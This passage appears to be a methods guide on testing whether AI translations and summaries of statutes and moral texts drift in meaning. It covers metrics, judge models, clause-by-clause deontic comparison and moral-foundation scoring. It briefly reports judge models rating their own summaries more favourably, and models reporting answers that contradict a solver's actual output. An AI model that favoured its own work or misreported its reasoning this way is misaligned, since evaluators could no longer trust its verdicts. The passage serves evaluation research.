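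A trained metric reflects the priorities of the people who rated its training examples. If those examples included few statutes, or the raters rarely took off marks for a softened verb, the metric has had little chance to learn that such changes matter. A score of 0.82 also doesn't show which word was wrong, and Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026), in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, note that these metrics are hard to interpret and generalize poorly to unfamiliar language pairs and subjects.

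### Human error annotation

In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), human annotators mark each faulty stretch of text and give it a category, such as mistranslation or omission, and a severity. In the standard formula, a major error carries a penalty of 5 points, a minor one 1 point and a punctuation error 0.1. Error Span Annotation (ESA) is a simpler scheme that drops most of the categories and has annotators choose the overall score themselves.

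MQM is the most useful of the general-purpose methods for studying drift because annotators record what went wrong and where. The total score leaves out that information. One "may" in place of "shall" carries a 5-point penalty if the annotator considers it major, the same as five clumsy phrases. The total also doesn't show whom the errors favor, since an error that helps applicants receives the same penalty as one that helps the authority. Testers who use MQM should therefore keep the individual annotations.

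### Entailment and question answering

Faithfulness checks for summaries usually compare the summary with its source, so they need no reference summary. Entailment checks such as AlignScore and MiniCheck use a trained model to estimate whether the source entails each summary sentence.

This check should catch the missing exception. "The authority shall refuse an application" does not follow from the licensing rule, because some applicants have a genuine reason. The change from "shall" to "may" is harder to detect. Standard deontic logic, the formal study of duties and permissions, treats whatever is obligatory as also permitted, so a checker could correctly conclude that "shall refuse" entails "may refuse". Running the check in both directions would catch the change, since "may refuse" does not entail "shall refuse", but a two-way check suits only full paraphrases.

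In a question-answering check, one model writes questions about the text, another answers them from the summary and again from the source, and the score is the share of answers that match. The check detects a change in meaning only if a question covers it. "Who refuses the application?" and "What does the applicant need?" have the same answers whether the verb is "shall" or "may". Only a question such as "Does the authority have a choice?" would reveal the change. Malin and colleagues add that these checks suit answers that appear directly in the text, but the force of a clause often has to be inferred.

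### Judge models

A judge model receives the source, its translation or summary, and a set of instructions, and returns a label, a score or a list of errors. GEMBA is a widely used set of judge prompts for translation, and G-Eval and FineSurE serve a similar purpose for summaries. Using a judge model is the most flexible approach, because evaluators can ask it about duties and exceptions directly.

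However, Koupaee and colleagues report that fluent writing often misleads judge models. When told that a summary is unfaithful, these models can give correct reasons that they otherwise miss, so their first verdicts don't reflect everything they can detect.

Language models used as judges can also misrate their own work. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages*, found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated its own summaries more favourably than other judges did, while Llama 3.1 70B rated its own less favourably. A drift test is safer if the judge did not write the translations or summaries it scores.

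### How well the scores agree with people

Min and colleagues also compared many of these scores on the same material. They had eight systems summarize 25 documents from each of six domains, including news, meetings and US government reports. Three crowd workers judged whether each summary sentence was faithful. The table gives the correlation between each score and the human faithfulness rating for English summaries, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none. The word-overlap and BERTScore figures cover five domains because the sixth had no reference summaries.

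| Score | Type | Government reports | Range across domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | Word overlap | 0.38 | −0.16 to 0.38 |
| ROUGE-2 | Word overlap | −0.10 | −0.17 to 0.13 |
| BERTScore | Embedding similarity | 0.02 | −0.16 to 0.11 |
| QAFactEval | Question answering | 0.37 | 0.33 to 0.53 |
| AlignScore | Entailment | 0.63 | 0.28 to 0.73 |
| MiniCheck | Entailment | 0.56 | 0.36 to 0.75 |
| G-Eval | Judge model | 0.67 | 0.37 to 0.67 |
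| FineSurE | Judge model | 0.69 | 0.42 to 0.70 |

None of the ROUGE or BERTScore correlations with faithfulness was statistically significant. This makes sense because these scores measure how closely a summary resembles another one, and two faithful summaries can select different facts. The ranking of the other methods is less certain, because the paper gives FineSurE's correlation on government reports as 0.69 in one place and 0.52 in another, and because the judge model was GPT-4o, from 2024. The wide variation in correlations across document types matters more than the ranking. A check that works on medical papers may do badly on meetings, so it may not work on statutes either.

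The human ratings need checking too. In an earlier benchmark, crowd workers saw one model's verdict before they gave their own. When two experts relabelled a sample, 95% of the workers' wrong labels matched the model's verdict. Min and colleagues instead showed their workers arguments for and against each sentence, and accuracy against the experts' labels rose from 80% to 93%. If raters in a drift test see a judge model's opinion first, their agreement with it is weak evidence that the judge is accurate.

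For translation, Almaghout and colleagues compared four judge models with professional annotators, measuring agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is interpreted like Cohen's kappa but also works for numerical scores. By convention, alpha must be at least 0.667 to support even tentative conclusions. Nearly all the results fell below that, including agreement between two people. On data from the 2025 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT25), they compared scores for 44 combinations of language pair and subject. In 20 of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with people significantly less than people agreed with each other, and in eight it agreed significantly more. The other three judges did worse.

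The judge models were weakest on some of the errors that matter most for drift. Almaghout and colleagues used F1 to measure how well two sets of annotations matched on older data with MQM labels. For omissions, F1 was 0.36 between people and 0.06 to 0.30 between models and people. For minor errors, it was 0.33 between people and 0.12 to 0.17 between models and people. The models came closer to human agreement on mistranslations, with 0.32 to 0.37 compared with 0.37 between people. A judge model is therefore more likely to agree with a person about a wrong word than about a missing exception.

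Model judges do not always follow explicit instructions. About 60% of the translations into Egyptian Arabic were in Modern Standard Arabic instead. Human annotators were told to give zero to a translation in the wrong variety, and they did. The models had the same rule but gave these translations high scores, apparently because they were otherwise accurate. A tester who adds "treat any change from 'shall' to 'may' as a major error" to a judge's prompt should insert some of these errors and check that the judge follows the instruction.

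Agreement also depends on what a score is used to rank. Almaghout and colleagues report that in WMT25's own comparison of metrics, judge models were best at ranking whole translation systems, but simpler scores based on word overlap and embeddings did better on individual passages. The best automatic methods for locating errors reached an F1 of only 9% to 13%, compared with 47% for people. Drift occurs in particular passages, so a metric's success at ranking systems is poor evidence that it can find drift.

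Yuan, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Culture-Aware Machine Translation in Large Language Models*, report a more favourable result for judge models. They used GPT-5-nano to score translated sentences from novels on five qualities, including fidelity to the source. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. τ was 0.42 to 0.49 between two bilingual annotators and 0.39 to 0.47 between the judge and people. For fidelity, the judge and people had a τ of 0.46, which means they would order about 73% of pairs the same way if there were no ties.

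But Yuan and colleagues dropped the cases where the two human scores differed by more than two points on a seven-point scale, then compared the judge with the average of the two scores in the remaining cases. The judge therefore had an easier task than the people did. The excluded cases may also be the ones with several accepted readings.

### Omissions and generalizations that count as faithful

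A score's high agreement with human judgments is useful only if the people were judging the right thing. Min and colleagues had a model called the Adjudicator weigh the arguments for and against each summary sentence before the crowd workers decided. It was instructed to count a sentence as consistent "even if it omits specific details" or uses broader terms than the source.

These rules are reasonable for news, where a report of a fire can leave out the street name and remain true. But a judge might also treat an exception to a legal duty as a specific detail, and accept "The authority shall refuse an application" as a shorter version of the licensing rule. The instructions also require the sentence to preserve the original meaning, so a careful judge could reject it, and the guidelines don't settle which judgment is right.

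Broader terms cause similar problems. Anyone who saw a spaniel saw a dog, but a rule against spaniels does not prohibit other dogs. A summary that turns a ban on semi-automatic rifles into a ban on firearms makes the rule much stricter, whereas the same generalization in a news story would do little harm.

Min and colleagues measure omissions separately. Their completeness score is the share of a document's key facts that the summary contains. The English government reports had about 25 key facts each on average, so dropping one exception would lower the score by about four percentage points. Even the best system covered 44% of the key facts in these reports, so one more omission would be hard to notice.

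The exception may also be lost before anyone scores the summary. Min and colleagues asked GPT-4o to write each key fact as a sentence with one idea and no linking words such as "but" or "because". Applying that instruction to the licensing rule could produce "The authority refuses applications" and "Some applicants have a genuine reason", with no "unless" in either. A summary could contain both facts and still lose the rule, so a clause-level check has to keep an exception attached to its duty.

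### Fluency is not evidence of faithfulness

Readers may trust a translation because it reads well. Griebel and Underwood (2026), in *Fluency and Faithfulness in Human and Machine Literary Translation*, tested whether more fluent translations are also more faithful, using 130,486 translated paragraphs from 106 novels in 16 languages. The translations came from human translators, Google Translate and TranslateGemma, a small open translation model.

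To measure fluency, Griebel and Underwood replaced every word with its part of speech and trained a classifier to tell translated paragraphs from ones originally written in English. The more a translation's grammar resembled original English, the higher its fluency score. For faithfulness, they used COMET-Kiwi. Both scores tended to fall as paragraphs got longer, so they controlled for length.

| Translations | Correlation between fluency and faithfulness |
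|---|---|
| All | −0.083 |
| Human | −0.078 |
| Google Translate | −0.051 |
| TranslateGemma | +0.013 |

A correlation of −0.083 means that one ranking accounts for less than 1% of the variation in the other, so a paragraph's fluency was almost no help in predicting its faithfulness score. The combined correlation is further from zero than the correlation for any single type of translator, which suggests that differences between human and machine translators produced some of it.

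Griebel and Underwood read the negative sign as a hint of the old conflict between natural English and closeness to the original, but they acknowledge that COMET-Kiwi may instead give higher scores to translations that copy the source's structure. To check the metric, they back-translated TranslateGemma's output and found that COMET-Kiwi scores were higher when the result was more similar to the source. This does not rule out the second explanation, since a word-for-word translation is also easier to reverse. The fluency measure has its own bias, because the original English novels dated from 1800 to 1930 and good modern prose may not resemble them. Settling the sign would require human ratings of faithfulness, but the study does not support the idea that a smooth translation is probably accurate.

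### Politeness moves toward the middle

Havaldar, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Style Alignment in Cross-Cultural Translation*, found something like flattening in tone. They trained a separate model for each language to rate politeness from 0 to 1, using messages between Wikipedia editors that native speakers had labelled. They compared messages originally written in Spanish, Japanese and Chinese with English messages translated into those languages. The standard deviation shows how widely the ratings spread.

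| Language | Written by native speakers | Translated from English |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| Japanese | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| Chinese | 0.20 | 0.13 |

Very rude and very polite messages were much rarer among the translations. If the English originals varied as much as the native Japanese messages, translation into Japanese removed over half of the variation. Some of that reduction may come from the politeness models used to measure it, which had a typical error of about 0.16 and were trained only on native writing. Uncertain predictions about unfamiliar text tend to fall near the middle of the scale. Politeness also differs from deontic force, since an order can be polite and still be an order.

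Standard quality scores did not track the loss of style, which matters when choosing a metric. For each translation system, Havaldar and colleagues measured how well politeness, intimacy and formality survived between each pair of languages, and compared the results with GEMBA and COMET-Kiwi quality scores. The two scores correlated with each other at roughly 0.65 to 0.89, but their correlations with style preservation were either negative or not statistically significant.

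Havaldar and colleagues tried to preserve tone by giving the translating model five examples of native writing in a suitable style. The correlation between the politeness of the source and that of the translation rose from 0.53 to 0.70. COMET-Kiwi went from 0.78 to 0.77 and GEMBA from 95.2 to 95.1, so someone watching only these quality scores would have concluded that nothing had improved. The study used old models, including GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, and current ones may preserve tone better. But the result is still a reason not to treat two quality scores as independent confirmation, since both can miss the same change.

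### Automatic bias flags

In *Ready to Translate, Not to Represent?*, Sayeedi, Alam and colleagues (2025) used translations into English to test two tools that look for bias directly. The first was a rule that compared each translation with a human reference. It flagged a translation if the embeddings of the two texts had a cosine similarity below 0.75 and either a word from a list of sensitive terms appeared in only one of the texts or the translation introduced a new name or group. The second was a judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which compared the same two texts for bias.

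Human annotators then reviewed 1,439 translations and found bias in 313.

| | Keyword rule | Judge model |
|---|---|---|
| Biased translations flagged | 313 | 299 |
| Biased translations missed | 0 | 14 |
| False alarms | 832 | 552 |
| Share of flags that were correct | 27% | 35% |

The rule's perfect detection rate is misleading because Sayeedi and colleagues drew 1,145 of the 1,439 translations from those the rule had flagged, and only 294 from those neither method had flagged. People found no bias in the 294, so the rate of missed bias among unflagged translations could still be as high as about 1%. In a large collection where most translations are unflagged, that could be many cases.

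One translation from Kazakh had "the teachings of Jesus" where the English reference had "Christ's message". The annotators labelled this as religious bias because "Christ" expresses a belief about who Jesus was and the name alone does not. The judge model reported no bias. The keyword rule flagged the sentence, but it detected the word "Jesus", not the loss of "Christ". It would have missed "the prophet", a larger doctrinal change, because neither "prophet" nor "christ" is on its list. The rule also flags only translations that score below 0.75 for similarity to the reference. This one scored 0.72 because it also differed from the reference in other ways. A translation that changed only "Christ" to "Jesus" would probably have scored above 0.75, so the rule would not have flagged it.

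The false alarms were often trivial. For one Estonian sentence, the reference was "I want to win at everything that I do in life", and the translation used "be successful" instead of "win". Both methods flagged sociocultural bias, and the judge explained that the focus had shifted from winning to success. The annotators saw no bias. About two-thirds of the judge's flags were wrong, so counting them does not measure how biased a model is, though the flags may help in choosing passages for a person to read.

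Both methods also compared the translation only with the English reference, not with the Kazakh source. If the Kazakh sentence used the name Jesus, the translation was faithful, and the difference came from the reference.

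## Checking duties, permissions and exceptions clause by clause

A summary can keep a duty but drop its exception, and a single score for the whole text won't reveal the omission. For statutes, contracts and other rule-like texts, it is more reliable to break each clause of the original and its translation or summary into parts, then compare the two part by part.

### Six cells for each clause

The tester writes one row for each duty, ban or permission in the source and fills in six cells. A simple example is Section 7 of New South Wales' *Firearms Act 1996 No 46*, which bans unlicensed guns.

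| Cell | Question | Section 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Person bound | Whose conduct does the rule govern? | Anyone |
| Deontic force | Must, must not, may or should? | Must not |
| Act | What conduct? | Possess or use a firearm |
| Condition | What has to be true before the rule applies? | None stated |
| Exception | What lifts the rule? | A licence or permit |
| Purpose | What reason does the text give? | None stated |

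"None stated" is worth recording because renderings often add details that the source leaves out. Under section 10, licence applicants are "to be provided with" information about storage and safety, but the section doesn't specify who must provide it. A summary that assigns this duty to the police is probably right, but the tester should still record it as an addition.

An exception can appear far from the rule it limits. Section 6 exempts police officers, soldiers and several other groups acting in the course of their duties. If a summary mentioned the police exemption, a tester who had read only section 7 would mark the exemption as invented. Testers therefore need to search the whole text for definitions and exemptions before they fill in any cells.

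A second person who has not seen the source should fill in the cells for the rendering, since someone who knows the exception may read it into a summary that lacks it. The tester then compares the rows, marks each cell as the same, missing, added, stronger, weaker or dependent on the reading, and notes whom each change favours. The tester should compare effects rather than wording. For example, "Nobody without a licence or permit may have or use a gun" moves the exception into the condition cell, but the outcome is the same in every case, so it counts as no change.

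### The firearms clause

The principles clause that GPT-3 turned into a warning about confiscation is a harder example. In *The Ghost in the Machine has an American accent*, an earlier version of that study, Johnson, Panai and colleagues (2022) call their source the "Australian National Firearms Act" and cite a 1996 agreement between police ministers. But the words are those of section 3 of the New South Wales Act, except that the excerpt has "supply" where the 1996 text has "sales", perhaps because of a later amendment. The Australian Capital Territory has a very similar section, but the copy in *Citation(s) from the GunPolicy.org literature library* requires owners to "establish" a genuine reason for having a gun, while the New South Wales Act and the excerpt use "prove".

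The excerpt in the 2022 version also includes subsection (2), which bans self-loading rifles except in special circumstances and contains the "genuine reason" requirement. The shorter excerpt lacks these details, which suggested that GPT-3 took them from its training data. If GPT-3 received the longer excerpt, it took them from the Act.

Here are two invented summaries of the principles in subsection (1).

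- Summary A: "Having or using a gun is a privilege that depends on public safety, which comes first. The Act aims to make people safer through strict controls and responsible storage and use, and to support a national approach to gun control."
- Summary B: "Having or using a gun is a privilege. The Act aims to make people safer through strict controls and responsible storage and use, and to support a national approach to gun control."

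| Cell | Section 3(1) | Summary A | Summary B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person bound | None stated; in effect, gun owners and users | Same | Same |
| Deontic force | May, as a "privilege" | Same | Same |
| Act | Possess and use firearms | Same | Same |
| Condition | Subject to the overriding need for public safety | Same | Missing |
| Exception | None stated | Same | Same |
| Purpose | Public safety, through strict controls and safe storage and use; a national approach | Same | Same |

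The Act supports every statement in Summary B, so a sentence-by-sentence entailment check would pass it. The summary mentions safety as an aim but leaves out that the Act puts safety above ownership, and this omission favours gun owners. Five of the six cells match, so a tester who reported that the summary was "83% preserved" would hide the only change that matters. Testers would do better to report how many changes occurred in each cell and whom they favoured.

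The explanatory note in New South Wales Parliament's *Firearms Bill 1996* (1996) is a useful control because it restates the principles almost word for word and merges the two points about safety into one sentence. If the people filling in the cells find a change of meaning there, their instructions need revising. Testers should also record which version of a law they used. New South Wales, for example, overhauled its gun laws after the Bondi Beach attack of December 2025, according to the law firm Criminal Defence Lawyers.

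### Obligation, permission and prohibition

Deontic logic gives the force cell a precise meaning. Write Op for "p is obligatory" and ¬ for "not". Prohibition and permission then follow:

Fp = O¬p (p is forbidden if there is a duty not to do it)

Pp = ¬O¬p (p is permitted if there is no duty not to do it)

A permitted act is optional only if not doing it is also permitted (Pp and P¬p), since obligatory acts are permitted too. Under section 11 of the firearms Act, the police commissioner "may issue a licence" or refuse, but can't issue one unless the applicant is "a fit and proper person". A summary in which every fit and proper person gets a licence therefore wrongly turns the commissioner's choice into a duty and treats one requirement as sufficient.

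In standard deontic logic, if paying tax is obligatory, then so is "paying tax or robbing a bank", because "A or B" is true whenever A is true. Park, Lee and Choi (2025) describe this result, known as Ross's paradox, in *Deontological Keyword Bias*. A strict logical check would therefore accept a summary that offered taxpayers this alternative, but a cell comparison would reject it because the act has changed.

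Exceptions are awkward too. "Nobody may use a gun" and "licence holders may use a gun" contradict each other if both hold without qualification. Defeasible deontic logic solves this by letting one rule defeat another. Horner, Mateis and colleagues (2025), in *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs*, use a notation in which conditions stand to the left of an arrow and the conclusion to the right, with [F] for forbidden and [P] for permitted. In that notation, the main part of section 7 needs three rules:

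r1: person ⇒ [F] use gun

r2: person, licensed ⇒ [P] use gun

r3: person, licensed, purpose outside the licence ⇒ [F] use gun

r2 > r1 and r3 > r2

The last line sets the priorities. The third rule comes from subsection (2), which makes it an offence for licence holders to use a gun for any purpose other than the one they gave as their genuine reason.

A conclusion holds if a rule supporting it applies and every applicable rule for the opposite conclusion is defeated. Suppose Ann has no licence and Bob has one for target shooting. Only r1 applies to Ann, so she may not use a gun. At the range, r1 and r2 both apply to Bob, and r2 defeats r1, so he may shoot. If he takes the gun hunting, r3 also applies and defeats r2, so he is breaking the law.

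Dropping r2 from a translation or summary bans Bob from the range, and dropping r3 lets him hunt. If only the priority of r2 over r1 is missing, the two rules block each other and the logic yields no conclusion about Bob at the range. A bulleted summary can have this fault if it lists the ban and the licence as separate points without connecting them.

### How well models turn legal text into rules

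Horner and colleagues had several models write such rules for 22 passages on complaint handling from Australia's Telecommunications Consumer Protections Code. They compared the output with 52 rules written by experts. These results are for the team's best prompt, with the models given one passage at a time.

| Model | Rules written | Conclusion matched an expert rule | Conclusion and conditions both matched |
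|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 57 | 44 | 36 |
| o4-mini | 51 | 39 | 30 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 47 | 42 | 31 |
| GPT-4o | 47 | 42 | 32 |

In this comparison, the models labelled every duty, permission and ban correctly, but they did worse on conditions. Among the rules whose conclusion matched the experts', 18% to 26% had different conditions. At best, a model fully reproduced 36 of the 52 expert rules (69%), and neither fine-tuning nor splitting the task between two models improved on that. These are older models, but the pattern suggests that someone who uses a model to fill in cells should check the conditions and exceptions most carefully.

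The scoring was somewhat harsh. Each expert rule could match only one model rule, so a model that correctly split a rule in two lost marks. The experts had also missed the suppliers' duty to explain their escalation process to customers who ask for urgent treatment, so when some models wrote a rule for it, that counted as an error.

One passage in the code allows a supplier to close a complaint only with the customer's consent or after complying with certain other clauses. It shows how the typical errors would change a rule:

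- Permission read as obligation: if the customer consents, the supplier must close the complaint. This happened with an early version of the prompt and not with later ones.
- "And" for "or": the supplier needs the customer's consent and must also have complied with the other clauses.
- Missing ban: the rules list the situations in which the supplier may close a complaint but omit the general ban on closing it.
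- Broken cross-reference: a permission depends on compliance with another clause, but no rule establishes when the supplier has complied, so the permission never takes effect.

A missing ban is probably the easiest omission to overlook in a summary. "The supplier may close your complaint if you agree" is true, but a customer could read it without learning that the supplier usually can't close the complaint otherwise.

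Experts make similar mistakes. One worked example in the prompt concerns a clause that forbids suppliers to disclose personal information unless the customer consents or disclosure is required to manage a complaint with the industry ombudsman. The example translates the ombudsman exception into a duty to disclose. Arguably, the exception only lifts the ban, and any duty to disclose would have to come from other rules.

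Horner and colleagues did not ask the models which rule overrides which, because few passages required it. Their results therefore don't show whether models can handle the priorities between rules that exceptions depend on.

They also cite a low human baseline. Three experienced coders independently translated the same parts of Australia's Copyright Act into this logic, and only about 3% of their rules had the same meaning. After the coders agreed on a common set of terms, the figure rose to between 26% and 53%. Testers should therefore agree on terms before they start, and have two people fill in the cells for a sample of clauses. Otherwise they may mistake differences between coders for differences between texts.

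### Testing whether a judge model can compare the cells

A judge model could fill in and compare the cells much faster than people, but some known habits could distort its answers.

Models tend to classify a sentence as a duty whenever it contains a modal word. Park and colleagues gave models 445 everyday sentences that people don't normally regard as stating obligations, and asked whether each was deontic. They then added "must", "should", "ought to" or "have to".

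| Model | Judged deontic without a modal word | With a modal word |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2% | 98% |
| GPT-4o mini | 4% | 96% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1% | 86% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 54% |

Some of this increase is reasonable. "You should take an umbrella" expresses a kind of "should", so a model that calls it deontic isn't clearly wrong. The modal words also raised people's average rating for everyday sentences, from 1.90 to 3.33 on a scale from 0 (no obligation) to 5 (clear obligation), but GPT-4o's average rose much more, from 0.10 to 4.90.

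For legal texts, the opposite error may be more serious. When sentences about real duties had no modal word, people still rated them 3.11 on average, while GPT-4o rated them 0.30. Laws often create duties and permissions without modal words. The principles clause of the firearms Act has no "must" or "may", and its force depends on the word "privilege". Conversely, under section 10 a licence applicant "must" be at least 18, but this is a condition for applying, not a duty. A judge model that relied on modal words would misread both clauses. Park and colleagues report that labelled examples with worked reasoning reduced the bias.

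Models also tend to accept conclusions that the source doesn't quite support. Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Know Your Limits* using ContractNLI, a dataset built from 607 real non-disclosure agreements. Each item pairs contract text with a statement that the text entails, contradicts or leaves open (neutral). The original labels reflected how a lawyer would normally read the contract. Wang and colleagues relabelled 400 items by a stricter standard, under which the text entails a statement only if the statement must be true whenever the text is true.

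They changed 109 labels, or 27%. Of these, 71 went from entailment to neutral and 18 from contradiction to neutral. In one neutral item, the contract covers all information "regardless of the way or form in which it is disclosed", and the statement is that confidential information may include spoken information. Most readers would accept the statement, but it requires the unstated assumption that speech is one of those forms. Even under the strict definitions, the two annotators agreed on only 81% of items (κ = 0.627), and they mostly disagreed over whether a statement was entailed or neutral.

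A drift test that applied the strict standard would flag many faithful summaries, while a looser standard could let a model add whatever seems plausible. The tester can avoid both problems by marking such cells "needs an assumption", recording the assumption, and asking the expert panel whether the accepted readings include it.

Wang and colleagues then tested five models against the new labels. The models either answered directly or translated both texts into formal logic first. The team also ran the translations through a solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical statements can all be true together. A model that always answered "neutral" would score 48%.

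| Model | Direct answer | Answer after translating into logic | Solver's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1% | 83.0% | 74.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4% | 64.2% | 45.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0% | 65.3% | 60.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1% | 69.1% | 48.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9% | 58.6% | 42.1% |

When the models answered directly, they wrongly treated a neutral statement as entailed in 12% to 30% of all items, and made the opposite error in 1% to 10%. A judge model that made the first error would miss additions in a summary. Translating into logic helped Claude a lot and two other models a little, but the remaining two did slightly worse. Although the prompt told the models to get their answers by running the solver, all of them sometimes gave answers that conflicted with the solver's real output. A judge's logical notation therefore doesn't show that it followed the logic, and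 testers should run the solver themselves.

The most direct way to evaluate a judge is to plant errors in renderings that experts have approved. The tester changes one cell at a time and mixes the altered versions with untouched ones. The tester should calculate detection rates separately for each type of error, since a judge that catches every "must" changed to "may" could still miss most lost exceptions. As with repeated runs, if the judge catches all 59 planted errors of one type, the tester can rule out a miss rate above about 5% for that type.

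False alarms matter as much when drift is rare. Suppose 30 of 1,000 clauses have lost an exception, and the judge catches 90% of them but also flags 10% of the other 970. It will flag 27 clauses correctly and 97 incorrectly, so a person has to check each flag before it counts as drift.

The planted errors should also favour each side equally often, so that the tester can compare the judge's detection rates for the two sides.

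### The outcome test

Comparing cells shows how a text has changed, but not whether anyone would act differently as a result, which an outcome test measures directly. The tester randomly divides volunteers into two groups, gives one the original and the other the rendering, and asks both to decide the same cases. One case might be whether Bob, who has a licence for target shooting, may take his gun hunting. The volunteers can answer "yes", "no" or "the text doesn't settle it".

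The obvious result to report is how often the two groups decide differently, but people who read the same text also disagree. Leaving aside the third answer for simplicity, let p be the share of the original's readers who answer "yes" and q the share of the rendering's readers who do. If the tester picks one person at random from each group, the chance that their answers differ is

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)

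If a share p of source readers and a share q of rendering readers answer "yes" to a question about a clause, a random pair with one reader from each group will disagree about whether the answer is "yes" with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). For a perfect rendering with p = q = 0.7, this is still 42%, because readers of the same text also disagree. Subtracting the average disagreement within the two groups, p(1 − p) + q(1 − q), leaves (p − q)². The simplest measure is q − p, which is zero for a perfect rendering and also shows the direction of the change. If the share of people who choose "the text doesn't settle it" falls, the rendering may have closed a question that the source left open.

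With about 60 people per group, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a drop in "yes" answers from 90% to 70%. About 30 per group give the same chance of detecting a drop to 60%. Each person can decide many cases, so testing more clauses doesn't necessarily require more people.

The choice of cases matters more than their number. One insurance policy covers car accessories only "while in or on the car". If a paraphrase drops those words, both groups will still agree that the policy covers a satnav damaged in a crash. The omission shows up only in a case where the satnav is damaged somewhere else, such as the owner's kitchen. Every condition and exception therefore needs a pair of cases that differ only in whether it applies.

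The group with the original may also misunderstand it, especially if it is a statute. A clear summary could lead to better decisions than the original text would, and the test would record the improvement as drift. Having a few lawyers decide the same cases from the original would show which group was closer to the law.

Using models in place of human readers would cost less, but Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, found the models' decisions unstable. They asked 15 models whether an insurance policy covered the loss in each of 138 scenarios, including the satnav case, based on how ordinary English speakers would understand a key word. They worded the question in nine ways, for example by reversing "yes or no" or adding a "not". An earlier study had collected decisions on the same scenarios from over 1,300 people, about 30 per scenario.

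Only 9 of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario produced the same decision for all nine wordings. Some wordings would confuse people too, such as asking whether the model disagrees that someone is not covered. But even without the four most disruptive wordings, decisions were unanimous in only 33% of cases. GPT-4 was much more consistent than most models, making the same decision for at least seven of the nine wordings in 125 of the 138 scenarios. In *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation?*, Waldon, Schneider and colleagues (2025) also reversed chatbots' readings of legal terms with very small changes to the prompt.

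A model's decisions can be stable and still differ from people's. At its best, GPT-4 matched the human majority on 83% of scenarios, after Purushothama and colleagues had used the human answers to set its cut-off between "covered" and "not covered". Always answering "covered" would have scored 61%. In one scenario, the policy covers a sudden flow of water "from an internal source", and a bathtub full of paint cracks and leaks through the floor. GPT-4 strongly favoured paying the claim, but only 17% of people did.

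Most of these models had little training beyond predicting text and following instructions, so the results may not apply to newer ones. Purushothama and colleagues cite a follow-up in which GPT-5 with reasoning was fairly stable across wordings but still didn't match human judgments well. Before using a model as a reader, testers can check how well it matches people by giving it the original text and comparing its decisions with those of the people who read it.

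## Measuring whether a rendering leans toward particular values

An outcome test can reveal that readers of a summary would decide more cases in favour of gun owners. It is less useful for preambles, statements of principle and moral teachings, which set out what matters most but may not decide any particular case. For these passages, a tester needs to measure the values themselves. One method scores how strongly a text expresses each of several moral concerns. Another places the text on a scale from opposing a position to supporting it. Researchers have used both methods mainly on social media posts and news, so the results are only indirect evidence about laws and scriptures.

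### Moral foundations theory

Moral foundations theory, which Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph introduced in 2004, traces moral judgements to a few innate intuitions that culture and experience shape. The original version has five foundations, each named after a virtue and the opposite vice.

| Foundation | Main concern | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Care/harm | Protecting people from suffering | "The state shall protect children from violence." |
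| Fairness/cheating | Justice and honest dealing | "Courts shall treat like cases alike." |
| Loyalty/betrayal | Standing by one's group | "Every citizen shall defend the nation." |
| Authority/subversion | Respect for rank and tradition | "Children shall obey their parents." |
| Sanctity/degradation | Keeping sacred things pure | "No one shall defile a holy place." |

Psychologists call care and fairness the individualizing foundations because they protect individuals, and call the other three the binding foundations because they protect groups. Skórski (2026) explains in *Moral Semantics Survive Machine Translation* that most people value care and fairness highly, while religious people, conservatives and members of collectivist cultures also tend to value the binding foundations highly. A model that habitually played down the binding foundations would therefore make many scriptures and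 traditional laws look more individualistic than they are.

### Changes in intensity and in ranking

In *Exploring LLMs’ Ability to Spontaneously and Conditionally Modify Moral Expressions*, Greco, La Cava and colleagues (2025) used the theory to measure how language models change the texts they edit. The classifier ME2-BERT scored each text from 0 to 1 on every foundation, before and after editing, and the team calculated two measures from the scores.

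The vertical shift, or v-shift, measures the change in intensity. It first adjusts each score x:

φ(x) = x + γ / (1 + exp(−β(x − τ)))

The team set γ to 0.5, β to 10 and τ to 0.5. V-shift is the average change in the adjusted scores:

v-shift = (1/5) Σ [φ(score after) − φ(score before)]

where the sum runs over the five foundations. The adjustment gives extra weight to changes around 0.5, the usual threshold for deciding that a foundation is present. A rise from 0.4 to 0.6 counts as 0.43, while a rise from 0.1 to 0.3 counts as only 0.25. V-shift can range from −1.5 to +1.5, and a positive value means that the text has become more moralized overall.

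The horizontal shift, or h-shift, measures the change in ranking. Five foundations form ten pairs, and h-shift is the share of those pairs whose order reverses:

h-shift = (number of reversed pairs) / 10

It is 0 if the ranking stays the same and 1 if it turns upside down.

V-shift alone can hide a serious change. Suppose the source puts authority first and the summary puts care first.

| | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Sanctity |
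|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Summary | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Care gains exactly what authority loses, so v-shift is 0 even though the summary has replaced the text's main value. H-shift is 0.3 because three pairs have changed order: care and authority, care and fairness, and authority and fairness.

H-shift doesn't show the direction of a change, because it would also be 0.3 if care ranked first in the source and authority ranked first in the summary. It doesn't reflect changes, however large, that leave the ranking the same, and it counts trivial reversals, such as scores of 0.02 and 0.03 trading places.

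To show the direction of drift, a tester should report the signed change in each foundation. It may also help to calculate a single balance, the average of the three binding scores minus the average of the two individualizing scores. In the example, this balance falls from 0.08 to −0.42, a shift of 0.5 toward individualizing values. If the balance falls across many texts, including those that already leaned toward individualizing values, the drift is directional.

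### What happened when models revised, rewrote and continued texts

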